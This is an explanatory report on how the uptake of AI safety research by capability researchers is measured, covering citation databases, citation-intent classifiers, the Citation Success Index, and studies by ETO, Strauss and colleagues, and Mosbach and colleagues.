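# How AI safety research is cited and used by the people who build AI systems

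## What counts as uptake and how it is measured

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting against their developers' intentions. Some safety researchers study the insides of models to find out why they produce particular outputs. Others test how easily a user can trick a model into misbehaving, or look for training methods that make models more dependable. Most AI research is capability research, which aims to build systems that can do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Capability researchers are people who mainly do this kind of work. Their use of safety research results can be partly measured, and most of the tools for doing so come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations.

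Safety researchers and the people who build AI systems overlap a good deal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three companies that train leading models, publish both safety and capability research, and the same person may write a safety paper one year and a capability paper the next. Single papers can also be hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly, which can make the model both less offensive and more useful as a product. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks (standard tests) rose with general capability and with the amount of computation spent on training. The paper proposes defining safety research by goals that can be separated empirically from general progress, which would probably exclude some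 work now labeled as safety research.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes a division of labour in which safety researchers improve the balance between safety and capability while other people advance capability. This only works if the second group uses the first group's results, since a safeguard protects nobody if the people training the system have never heard of it. But capability researchers may also adopt a safety method because it makes models stronger, in which case its citations rise while the balance between safety and capability stays the same. Measures of uptake therefore show how widely research is used, and whether it did any good has to be assessed separately.

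### Four kinds of uptake

Uptake is any use of a piece of research by other people. Citation is the easiest kind to count. It also takes the least effort, since an author can copy a reference from someone else's paper without opening the work.

Reading leaves almost no public trace. Surveys and interviews can reveal it, but they are limited by what people remember and who responds. For this reason, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) combined a citation graph of 185,384 papers with a survey that asked people what they read and which ideas they used day to day.

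Adopting a method means running the code, training on the dataset or applying the technique. Academics who do this normally cite the source, but engineers at companies often aren't writing a paper in which they could cite it.

Another form of uptake is a change in how developers train or test their systems, such as adding a test before release or dropping a training signal that models had learned to exploit. The main public evidence is in the technical reports and system cards that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, and developers decide what to include in them.

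Research can easily have one of these kinds of uptake without the others. Thousands of papers may cite a warning without it changing any training run. Developers rarely write a paper just because they ran a test, so even a test they all run may have a modest citation count. Most quantitative work still measures citations because those are the data available.

### Choosing and labelling the papers

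A citation study must first decide which papers count as safety papers, and that decision can determine much of the result. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broad definition that included technical and policy research on the whole life of a product, before and after release. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, the study classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as safety papers. An earlier dataset, on which the study partly relied, covered only technical work done before release. The two definitions would give different citation totals for the same companies in the same years.

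*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences. It treats safety and ethics as separate communities, with over 80% of collaborations staying within one or the other. A study that counts work on fairness and privacy as safety research therefore combines two groups that seldom write papers together and may well have different readers.

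The mix of work counted as safety research also changes over time. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%, and agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. According to the study, shares are unstable for years with fewer than fifty papers. Citations to "safety research" could therefore rise or fall over those years even if nobody changed how they treat any particular line of work.

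Some researchers compile a list by hand from syllabuses and landmark papers instead of using keyword searches. The list includes fewer irrelevant papers, but people put papers on syllabuses partly because they are famous, so the list will look well cited even if the field as a whole is not.

Researchers must next choose the pool of papers whose citations they will count, such as everything at a few large conferences or everything that a database files under computer science. They then have to label each paper as safety, capability or something else, and with tens of thousands of papers they use a program that reads titles and abstracts. The program's mistakes do not cancel out. When Mosbach and colleagues checked their program by hand, every paper it had labelled as interpretability (research on what happens inside a model and why it gives its outputs) deserved the label, but it had found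 only 42% of the interpretability papers. They regarded this as cautious, but it can overstate outside interest in interpretability, because when the program misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations of interpretability work are counted as coming from outside the field. They guarded against this by repeating the count on conference papers whose subject track they knew.

A study needs a rule for papers that belong to both groups. It can count them twice, leave them out or give them a third label, and it makes sense to report how much the result changes with each choice.

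### Collecting the links

With both sets of papers in hand, the researcher looks up who cites whom. There are four databases that matter most here.

*The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes a free index that the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015. In January 2023 it held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. Its software gathers records from more than fifty sources, including publishers, preprint servers (sites where authors post papers before or without peer review) and its own web crawler. It then extracts the reference list from each paper's PDF and matches every entry to a known paper by an approximate comparison of titles and authors. Kinney and colleagues acknowledge that extraction from PDFs is difficult and error-prone. If a title is garbled, the index can miss a citation. Forum posts are harder still to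 track because they are web pages, with no PDF for the software to read.

OpenAlex is the other large open index. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) introduced it in *OpenAlex* soon after Microsoft retired the Academic Graph, which many earlier studies had relied on. The index includes most preprints but omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites, so Strauss and colleagues collected those papers from the companies' pages.

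Scopus is a subscription database run by the publisher Elsevier, which selects the journals and conference series it covers. For ordinary journal articles, the choice between Scopus and OpenAlex makes little difference. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found 2.4% fewer computer-science publications from leading journals in OpenAlex than in Scopus, and the two counts were within 10% of each other for 74% of institutions. Machine learning research, however, appears mostly at conferences and as preprints, so close agreement on journals is only weak evidence that the databases cover it equally well. Scopus tends to omit papers that exist only as preprints.

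Google Scholar is a free tool that crawls the web for research papers and counts each paper's citations, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues, 2021) compared it with five other sources, using some 3.1 million citations to about 2,500 documents from 2006. Google Scholar had the largest coverage overall, according to the summary in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024). An earlier comparison of similar size found that it included nearly all the citations in Scopus and Web of Science (another subscription index), as well as others. However, results for documents from 2006 are a poor guide to coverage of company blog posts from 2025. Google Scholar also has no bulk download and no labels for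 why one paper cites another, so it is better for checking a single paper than for mapping a field.

None of the four handles informal publication well, and much safety research is published informally. Mosbach and colleagues note that a vast amount of work on the inner mechanisms of models has appeared on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and on company blogs such as Anthropic's, and that their own study may miss influential work there. A database may have no record of a post that many papers cite, and it usually doesn't count a post's own citations of papers. A low count for work published mainly on forums therefore reflects the database's coverage as well as readers' interest.

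Strauss and colleagues filled in missing citation counts from several online services. This is better than leaving zeros, but it favors papers whose counts come from services that index more publications.

### Correcting for age, size and shared authorship

Raw citation counts favour older papers, which have had more time to be cited. The usual remedies are to compare only papers from the same year, or to count only citations from a fixed period after publication, such as the first two years.

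Citation counts are easy to misread when fields differ in size. Suppose a safety paper has 120 citations from a pool of 2,000 safety papers and 80 from a pool of 40,000 capability papers, with each citing paper counted once. Capability papers supply 40% of the citations, which looks like substantial interest from outside safety research. But 6% of the safety papers cite the work, compared with 0.2% of the capability papers, so a safety paper is thirty times as likely to cite it.

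Both percentages are correct, but the 40% describes only the audience of one paper. The 0.2% is the relevant figure for whether capability researchers use safety work, because it describes the habits of a field. That rate depends, however, on which capability papers are counted. Suppose that the safety paper has no bearing on the subjects of 36,000 of the 40,000 capability papers, and that all 80 citations come from the remaining 4,000. The rate among papers with any reason to cite it is then 2%. A study that reports a rate should explain which papers it put in the denominator and why.

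Averages cause a different problem, because a handful of papers collect most of the citations in any field. The Citation Success Index gets round this by comparing papers in pairs. For groups A and B it is the probability that a random paper from A has more citations than a random paper from B:

CSI(A, B) = (number of pairs in which A's paper has more citations) ÷ (number of papers in A × number of papers in B)

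A value of 50% means neither group has an advantage. Bibliometricians devised the index to compare journals, and Mosbach and colleagues used it to compare branches of language-processing research year by year.

Here is a second invented example. Group A has three papers with 2, 5 and 60 citations, and group B has three with 3, 4 and 10. The mean is about 22.3 for A and 5.7 for B, so A appears to do roughly four times as well. Now compare the papers in pairs. A's paper with 2 citations beats none of B's, the one with 5 beats two of them and the one with 60 beats all three. That makes five wins in nine pairs, a Citation Success Index of 5/9, or 56%. Nearly all of A's lead in the mean came from one paper. (No two papers here have the same count. Where ties occur, a study needs a rule, for instance counting each as half a win.)

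The Citation Success Index is the right measure of how a typical safety paper fares, but it can badly understate what the field as a whole has contributed. If the paper with 60 citations had 6,000, the index would still be 56%. When a single safety paper changes how everybody trains models, the mean rises but the index barely changes.

A study that compares institutions has to decide how to credit papers they wrote together. If a paper has authors from two universities and a company, full counting credits each of the three with the whole paper and all its citations. Fractional counting gives each institution a share equal to its share of the authors. In an example from Strauss and colleagues, two of a paper's four authors are from OpenAI, so OpenAI receives half the paper and half its citations. Fractional counting reduced their sample by around two-fifths. The method assumes that all authors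 contributed equally. It also needs a rule for people with more than one employer. Strauss and colleagues allowed one affiliation per author and preferred institutions in their study, so someone who works for both a university in the study and a company outside it counts wholly for the university.

One further measure concerns position. Betweenness centrality shows how often a paper lies on the shortest route through the citation network between two other papers. For every pair of papers s and t, one counts the shortest chains of citations that connect them and works out what fraction pass through paper v. The sum over all pairs is the betweenness of v:

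BC(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) ÷ σ(s, t)

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest chains between s and t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that go through v. If safety and capability research formed two dense clusters with one paper connecting them, that paper would score very high even with few citations. Mosbach and colleagues plotted betweenness against citation counts for their conference papers and saw no relationship, so betweenness does measure something that citation counts miss, but it is less clear what. A survey article that cites widely in two fields can connect them even if no one in either field uses the work it describes.

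### What each citation is for

A citation adds one to a paper's citation count whether it supports a general remark in the opening paragraph ("concerns about safety have grown") or identifies the training method that the citing paper uses. Several teams have tried to distinguish these two kinds of citation automatically.

Semantic Scholar's citation labels come from a model introduced in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019). The model sorts citations by three purposes. A background citation gives context about a problem, concept or topic. A method citation indicates that the citing paper uses the cited work's method, tool, approach or dataset. A result comparison compares the citing paper's findings with those of the cited work. Of the 11,020 citations in the paper's dataset, drawn from 6,627 papers in computer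 science and medicine, 58% were background, 29% method and 13% result comparisons.

The model works from the words around the citation. It turns each word into a list of numbers, processes the sequence in both directions, weights the words by how informative they are and outputs a probability for each purpose. It was also trained on two side tasks, predicting the title of the section in which a citation appeared and whether a sentence needed a citation at all. The answers to both can be extracted automatically from any paper, so the team could use far more text than people had labelled by hand. Crowd workers supplied most of the hand labels, and on a sample of 100 they agreed with a trained expert 86% of the time.

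Precision is the share of such a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 averages that score over the categories. The best version reached a macro F1 of 84.0. For method citations, which matter most here, precision was 89.5% and recall was 80.8%. The test contained 613 method citations, so the model found about 495, missed about 118, and wrongly labeled about 58 other citations as method citations. It would have reported about 553 in total, about 10% too few. Its most common error was labeling citations as background, the largest category.

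Later systems improved on this by a few points. *CitePrompt* (2023) reports a macro F1 of 86.33 on the same data and lists another system at 88.93. Some of its mistakes went in the opposite direction, with 6.8% of background citations mislabeled as method. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) gave general-purpose language models the same three definitions and told them to assign exactly one class to each citation. Errors of this size are tolerable when comparing thousands of citations, but for one safety paper with twenty citations from capability papers, reading the twenty sentences would be quicker and safer.

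The categories themselves are a more serious problem. Earlier schemes had separate labels for citations that extend the cited work or give it as the motivation for a new project. Cohan and colleagues merged these into "background" because they considered such fine categories rare and of little use for analysing many papers at once. But if a capability researcher changes direction because of a safety finding, this scheme may well label the citation "background", even though the finding strongly influenced the research. *CitePrompt* also tended to misclassify "extends" citations as "background" on an older dataset that kept six labels. A large share of background citations is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used the work.

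Semantic Scholar's second label, "highly influential", goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). An expert read 465 citations between language-processing papers and sorted them into incidental ones (related work and comparisons) and important ones (using or extending the cited work). Only 14.6% were important. A second expert checked a subset and agreed with 93.9% of the judgments, so people find the distinction fairly easy. The best program found 90% of the important citations at a precision of 65%. Among the 465 citations, that would mean catching about 61 of the 68 important ones and wrongly flagging about 33 incidental ones.

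Those figures are for the 2015 program. Semantic Scholar's rule, as Kinney and colleagues describe it, draws on the same work but is simpler. It flags a citation as highly influential if the citing paper cites the work at least three times in sentences that cite nothing else, if the citing sentence contains wording such as "build upon", "following" or "inspired by", or if that sentence refers to a table or figure, which suggests a direct comparison. The rule can therefore flag a paper's citation of a safety method because the paper compares itself with that method in a results table, even if the paper adopts none of it.

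The rule also excludes every pair of papers that share an author. This keeps people from inflating their own scores and is sensible for most purposes, but it misses some of the most direct uptake of safety research. If a researcher at a company develops a safety technique and then uses it in a capability paper with different colleagues, the citation can never count as highly influential. Valenzuela and colleagues had treated a shared author as a sign that the new paper was likely to extend the old one, and this was among the more useful clues in their tests.

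### Use that leaves no citation

Some ideas become so familiar that people keep using them but stop citing their source, which sociologists call obliteration by incorporation. For example, hardly anyone who trains a neural network cites a paper for backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting the network's internal weights. A lack of citations therefore doesn't show that an idea has fallen out of use.

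Papers sometimes mention earlier work by name without attaching a citation. To detect these mentions, Valenzuela and colleagues had a program learn the nicknames of papers, such as "Stanford parser", and search for them. For 50 papers it collected 119 names and descriptions. An expert judged 115 of them relevant but only 46 complete enough to identify the work unambiguously, since a fragment such as "named entity" appears in many unrelated papers. Used alone, the names and descriptions were only slightly better than chance at identifying important citations. When the program was set to find 90% of the important citations, 17% of the citations it selected were important, compared with 14.6% of all citations. The names and descriptions also came only from papers that cited the work somewhere, so the method could not have found a paper that used an idea without citing it at all.

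Citations of a safety technique may fall because capability researchers have lost interest in it or because it has become ordinary practice. Telling which requires looking for the technique itself, under any name, in methods sections, published code and system cards. Anyone who claims that a technique has been absorbed should have to show it, because absorption could be used to explain away any low count. The evidence needs to include a dated first statement of the idea, a later practice that matches it, and some sign that the later group got the idea from the earlier work, such as a shared author or an acknowledgement. Without such a sign, the later group may have worked out the idea independently.

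## Citation counts for safety research as a whole

The broadest figures on AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with an average of 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

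By these figures, safety research gets more citations per article than AI research in general. But ETO counts a very wide range of work as safety research, and an average doesn't show whether the citations came from other safety researchers or from the rest of the field.

### What the 45,000 articles are

ETO's definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended job under real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. The topics that normally qualify include some that almost anyone would list, such as alignment with human intentions, monitoring and control, and reward specification (giving a system the goal its designers intended). They also include explainability, robustness to noisy or unfamiliar data, bias in models and datasets, methods for implementing a particular idea of fairness, and systems that coordinate well with people. For its earlier edition, ETO picked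 out prominent clusters of safety papers, with themes that included data poisoning (corrupting training data so that a model learns the wrong thing), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias.

The count could therefore include a paper on explaining an image model's diagnoses to doctors, which many people who call themselves safety researchers would never have come across. ETO deliberately made the definition broad, and it warns readers with a narrower idea of safety that its numbers may cover a different body of work from the one they have in mind.

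The definition also excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and research agendas. Excluding research agendas could affect the citation figures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's best-known papers, sets out five technical problems for other people to work on, so a strict reader of ETO's rules would probably exclude it.

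ETO identified the 45,000 articles with a classifier instead of checking each one against the definition by hand. CSET staff first labelled a sample, and ETO then wrote simple rules based on keywords, publication year and similar clues, keeping those that were right at least 74% of the time. ETO used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, trained the classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. The classifier sometimes flags articles that have nothing to do with safety, and ETO asks readers to treat all the totals as estimates.

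ETO compares safety articles with an AI average that includes them, but this makes little difference. If they are 2% of the total, removing them lowers the average from 16 to about 15.8.

### Newer figures and the weight of a few papers

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* updated the data to cover 2019–2024. ETO credits authors at American organisations with 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation for AI as a whole gives around 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is now about 3%. For comparison, ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same period.

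The newer data also allow comparisons within a country. American safety articles average 48.1 citations, while ETO gives 33.9 for American AI articles of all kinds. For China, the figures are 35.5 and 22.3. Safety articles are therefore ahead by about 40% in the United States and 60% in China, compared with 75% in the older worldwide figures, which cover a slightly different period. Part of the worldwide gap probably comes from geography, because American authors write a larger share of safety articles (21%) than of AI articles (14%), and American articles get more citations whatever their topic.

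Article age, however, lowers the average citation count for safety research. Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. This may also be why the safety average fell from 33 to 28 between the two earlier editions, since the second dropped the articles from 2017 and added a very large number from 2023.

The bigger difficulty is that these figures are all means. ETO publishes separate figures for "top-cited" articles, the most-cited 10% of safety articles from each publication year. Combining them with the overall figures shows how much of each mean comes from those articles. The last two columns below are calculated from ETO's numbers.

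| Authors from | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share of citations held by top-cited articles | Citations per article, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 68% | 18 |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 65% | 14 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 79% | 24 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 71% | 22 |
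| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 81% | 26 |

About 14% of the American articles received two-thirds of the American citations. Microsoft's articles average almost three times as many citations as China's, but 86 articles account for most of Microsoft's citations, and its other 240 average 26 each.

Citations are unevenly distributed in AI research generally, so this doesn't cancel safety's lead. But the averages don't show whether a typical safety article is cited more than a typical AI article. Medians would settle that, as would the Citation Success Index, which compares random pairs of papers. There is some evidence that the most-cited safety articles receive unusually many citations. Top-cited American articles on safety average 235 citations, while those on autonomy (self-driving vehicles, multi-agent systems and related topics) average 143.

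### Other ways of drawing the border

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for documents with the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. It found 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, with 3,971 citations in total. That is an average of 6.5 citations per document, less than a quarter of the average under ETO's broader definition of the same field.

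The figure is low partly because just over half the documents date from 2024 or 2025 and Scopus misses many preprints. The main reason, though, is probably the search phrase, "AI safety". Researchers who study how to fool an image classifier have little need to use it in an abstract, so the search misses most of the technical work that ETO includes. The most-cited result is an article on independent audits, with 104 citations. The search also returned some unrelated papers, such as a review of battery management for electric aircraft, which is among the twenty most cited.

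*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* shows how the share of papers counted as safety research depends on the definition. The twelve conferences it covers published 102,329 papers between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. A strict definition that counts only the first group gives a share of 2.8%, while counting all three groups gives 6.3%.

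Older studies had the same problem. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers from 1985 to 2019 on topics from value alignment to privacy, adjusting each search until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Most of the growth was in interpretability and explainability. But 929 of the papers had fuzzy systems among their keywords and 738 had genetic algorithms, two older branches of AI that have little to do with what most people now mean by safety. The study did not look at citations.

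*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used citations to identify safety research. Toner and Acharya searched CSET's Map of Science, which groups the world's papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other. A keyword search found 42 clusters that might contain safety research, and they kept eight after reading titles and abstracts from them. Those eight held 15,197 papers: 6,154 in clusters on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039 on reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from human behaviour or feedback. All the AI clusters together held over 1.9 million papers, so they concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research.

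Toner and Acharya grouped papers by their citation links and describe the safety clusters' size, growth and most-cited papers, but they do not report how many citations passed between those clusters and the rest of AI. Their method also tends to miss the safety research that capability researchers use most. If a paper on learning from human feedback has most of its citation links with ordinary reinforcement learning, it is grouped with that research, and Toner and Acharya acknowledge that they may have lost some relevant work this way. The papers left in a safety cluster are disproportionately those with links to other safety papers.

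AI researchers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for other AI researchers, and tried to turn philosophical worries into problems that engineers could work on. Yet CSET's map of research papers placed it in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, where the most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. This suggests that its strongest citation links at the time were with general discussions of AI risk. It may still have had many technical readers, because the map assigns each paper to only one cluster. CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, so these clusters come from an older version.

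### Safety papers at the main conferences

Capability researchers can only use safety research they know about, and conferences are one place they might find it. The three main machine-learning conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). They accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. A language model classified all of them by title and abstract, and put 2,328 (4.2%) under AI safety.

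In 2019 there were nine safety papers, 0.3% of those accepted. The share was 1.5% in 2023, then rose to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, when two conferences accepted 999 safety papers. These figures use a much narrower definition of safety than ETO's, because the model had one separate category for ethics and fairness and another for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The border between safety and these categories is fuzzy, and different instructions would have put some papers in different categories.

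Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) 286, safeguards 199, and scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to check) 164. These six subjects make up 89% of the total. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations, and only nine on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

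These numbers are small partly because of where people publish. A conference count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports, forum posts and rejected submissions.

The trend for interpretability also differs between counts. At these conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. *Whose Safety?* reports that interpretability made up more than half of all safety papers in 2020 and that its share then fell.

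About a quarter of the safety papers with full text available (roughly 600 of 2,300) have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The share was five of nine papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. The charity Open Philanthropy is by far the most common philanthropic funder, with 120 acknowledgements. These are minimum figures, since the search used a fixed list of names and covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgements of each paper.

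Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside the organisations set up to do safety research. This could itself be a kind of uptake. If a researcher who used to work on making models faster starts studying how to supervise them, safety research has influenced that person more than a citation would show. But many of the papers are on alignment training, which also makes models more useful as products. Titles and abstracts don't reveal whether the researchers cared about safety or simply found a popular topic. Acceptance at a conference also doesn't mean that other attendees read the paper.

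### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues compared how often generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities were cited. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025, and the study used fractional counting. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22. The companies had fewer than half as many papers (1,527 against 3,578) but about 50% more citations in total.

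Average citations per paper varied widely among the companies. OpenAI averaged 278, Meta 196, Anthropic 131, Google DeepMind 72 and Microsoft 32. Microsoft was barely ahead of the University of Washington, which had the highest average of the universities at 30. Google DeepMind received 58% of the companies' citations.

These averages cover all generative AI papers, including those on safety. The study covers 9,439 papers, of which 1,178 (12.5%) are on safety. Despite its name, the "all generative AI" row in the summary table seems to exclude the safety papers, because it adds up to 8,261 papers, exactly 1,178 fewer than the total. Dividing by that row's figure would give a safety share of 14% instead.

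Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities. The lead comes mainly from two categories, alignment and testing. Most of it disappears when they count papers instead of citations, although Google DeepMind still publishes more than any university. The universities are well ahead in citations for work on ethics and bias.

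It is unclear how much of alignment's lead in citations reflects interest in safety. The study's definition of alignment includes making systems functional and helpful as well as harmless, so a paper on getting a model to follow instructions better would count as alignment research. Capability researchers have good reason to cite such a paper whether or not they care about safety.

The study also reports two gaps in its data. Its main source, OpenAlex, contained no papers from Anthropic, so the study took these from Anthropic's website and an earlier dataset. Some citation counts were also missing and came from Google Scholar. Because Google Scholar has wider coverage, Anthropic's average of 131 is probably somewhat inflated compared with university averages that rest mostly on OpenAlex.

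The second gap is much larger. The paper that introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback to follow instructions, had about 13,000 citations but seems to be missing from the dataset, which contains only an earlier version under another title, with no citation count. The paper's authors were all at OpenAI, so the company should have received full credit. Adding the citations would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to more than 470, and the average for all five companies from 78 to about 87.

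The effect is even greater for safety research. Strauss and colleagues describe the paper as alignment research, and it has more citations than the 8,127 that all of Anthropic's papers in the dataset have in total. Including it would put OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic, whatever their order in the published totals. Because one missing record can overturn the ranking of institutions, the ranking is a poor guide to which of them does the most influential safety research, though adding the paper would widen the gap between the leading companies and the universities.

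Strauss and colleagues tested whether company papers are cited more because they cover more popular topics. They estimated each paper's chance of being among the 1% most cited, given its topic and whether it came from a company or a university. The chance was at most 1–2% for university papers and reached around 9% for company papers. However, the model doesn't account for the year of publication, and it treats missing citation counts as zero. It also can't separate the effect of research quality from the effects of a company's fame, its computing budget or the wide use of its AI models.

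### Who does the citing

None of these counts separates citations by capability researchers from citations by other safety researchers. No published study seems to do so for the field as a whole.

The closest figure to a citation count for the whole field comes from Azmi and colleagues, who remark that governance studies in their sample form fairly isolated groups, with less than 10% cross-referencing. That figure concerns two kinds of safety research, and it is hard to check because the methods they describe cover maps of co-authors and keywords but not how they traced references between groups. *Mind the Gap!* does not use citations, which it treats as a noisy and imperfect sign of how readers received a work. It prefers joint authorship as evidence that people engage with each other's research. That is reasonable for studying collaboration, but a capability researcher can use a safety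 method without writing a paper with its inventor.

ETO's average of 28 citations per article suggests indirectly that a fair number of the citations probably come from outside safety research. At that average, 45,000 articles have about 1.26 million citations. If all of these came from other safety articles, and there were 60,000 such articles, including some published after 2023, each would have to cite an average of 21 safety articles from the same six years. Some surely do, but that is a high average for a field this mixed. The outside citations include those from hospital researchers who cite a method for explaining diagnoses as well as those from people who train language models, so this estimate doesn't show how many come from AI developers.

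A proper citation count looks feasible. The conference classification already separates safety papers from general capability papers, its data are public, and its compilers suggest studying citation flow next. Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex could supply most of the links. Deciding how many citations to expect would be harder, because safety papers were rare until recently.

Between 2019 and 2024 the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (about 1.9%) were safety papers. If a capability researcher writing in 2025 cited twenty of the accepted papers, chosen without regard to subject, there would be a 31% chance of citing at least one safety paper. More than two-thirds of capability papers would therefore cite no safety paper from these conferences, even if capability researchers had no tendency to avoid them.

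## Interpretability research and language-processing researchers

Mosbach and colleagues studied how interpretability research, a field close to AI safety, affects the rest of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Theirs is probably the most complete study of uptake for any field near safety, because it combines data on who cites the research with a survey and hand-labelled papers.

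The field that language-processing researchers call interpretability and analysis is much wider than safety-motivated interpretability. It includes any paper that mainly aims at a deeper understanding of how language-processing systems behave or work internally. A study of why translation models mishandle rare words could qualify, even if its authors had no interest in safety.

### How the study worked

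The study began with 9,248 papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. Mosbach and colleagues then used Semantic Scholar to add every paper that these papers cited or that cited them, which produced a graph with 786,376 citation links. Conference organisers sort papers into subject tracks, which have included one for interpretability and analysis since 2020. A classifier assigned papers from elsewhere to one of eleven tracks or "other", based on their titles and abstracts.

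The classifier's F1 score was only 0.61, partly because many papers would fit several tracks. When it only had to decide whether a paper belonged to interpretability, it agreed with human annotators on 488 of 556 papers. All 68 mistakes were interpretability papers that it missed, and they made up about 13% of the papers in this sample that it placed outside the field.

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and had 138 respondents, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. PhD students made up 41%. The respondents included 27 industry researchers but only one NLP practitioner who was not a researcher, so the survey offers little evidence about engineers who build products. Two of the authors also read the titles and abstracts of the 556 papers and recorded each paper's themes by hand.

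### Who cites interpretability and why

Interpretability papers are cited relatively often. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine-translation paper from the same year. Only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better.

Most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the field. In the most reliable count, which uses only conference papers with tracks assigned by the organisers, 846 of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (37%) came from other interpretability papers. But interpretability papers were only about 7% of the conference papers with a listed track, so the average interpretability paper cited the field roughly eight times as often as the average paper on another subject. This is normal for a subfield. When Mosbach and colleagues compared tracks, interpretability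 was near the middle for the share of citations that came from within the same track.

Some researchers outside interpretability cite it much more than others. Among the conference papers, 11.2% of references in the large language models track were to interpretability work, compared with 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track. In the full citation graph, papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited it most. These areas are close to capability research, so the people whose attention matters most here know the field exists.

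It is less clear that language-processing researchers use interpretability research. The most-cited interpretability papers mainly receive background citations, while the most-cited papers from other tracks mainly receive method citations. This is partly because those other papers mostly introduce datasets, models and techniques, which people can hardly use without a method citation.

Mosbach and colleagues looked for stronger influence by collecting 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the field's ten most-cited papers. Over 33% proposed new methods. For instance, many papers that introduced new techniques for in-context learning (getting a model to do a task by showing it examples in the prompt) cited a study of why such examples help. Mosbach and colleagues present these papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability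 never improves models.

The counterexamples are real, but a third may simply be the usual share of NLP papers that propose new methods, since 32% of the fifty most-cited papers from other tracks also did so. The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, which seldom show whether a method was based on the cited finding. Some of the influence also came from test data. Many papers proposing new ways to reduce bias cited two datasets that measure stereotypes in language models, and researchers can use these datasets to score a model without learning anything about how it works internally.

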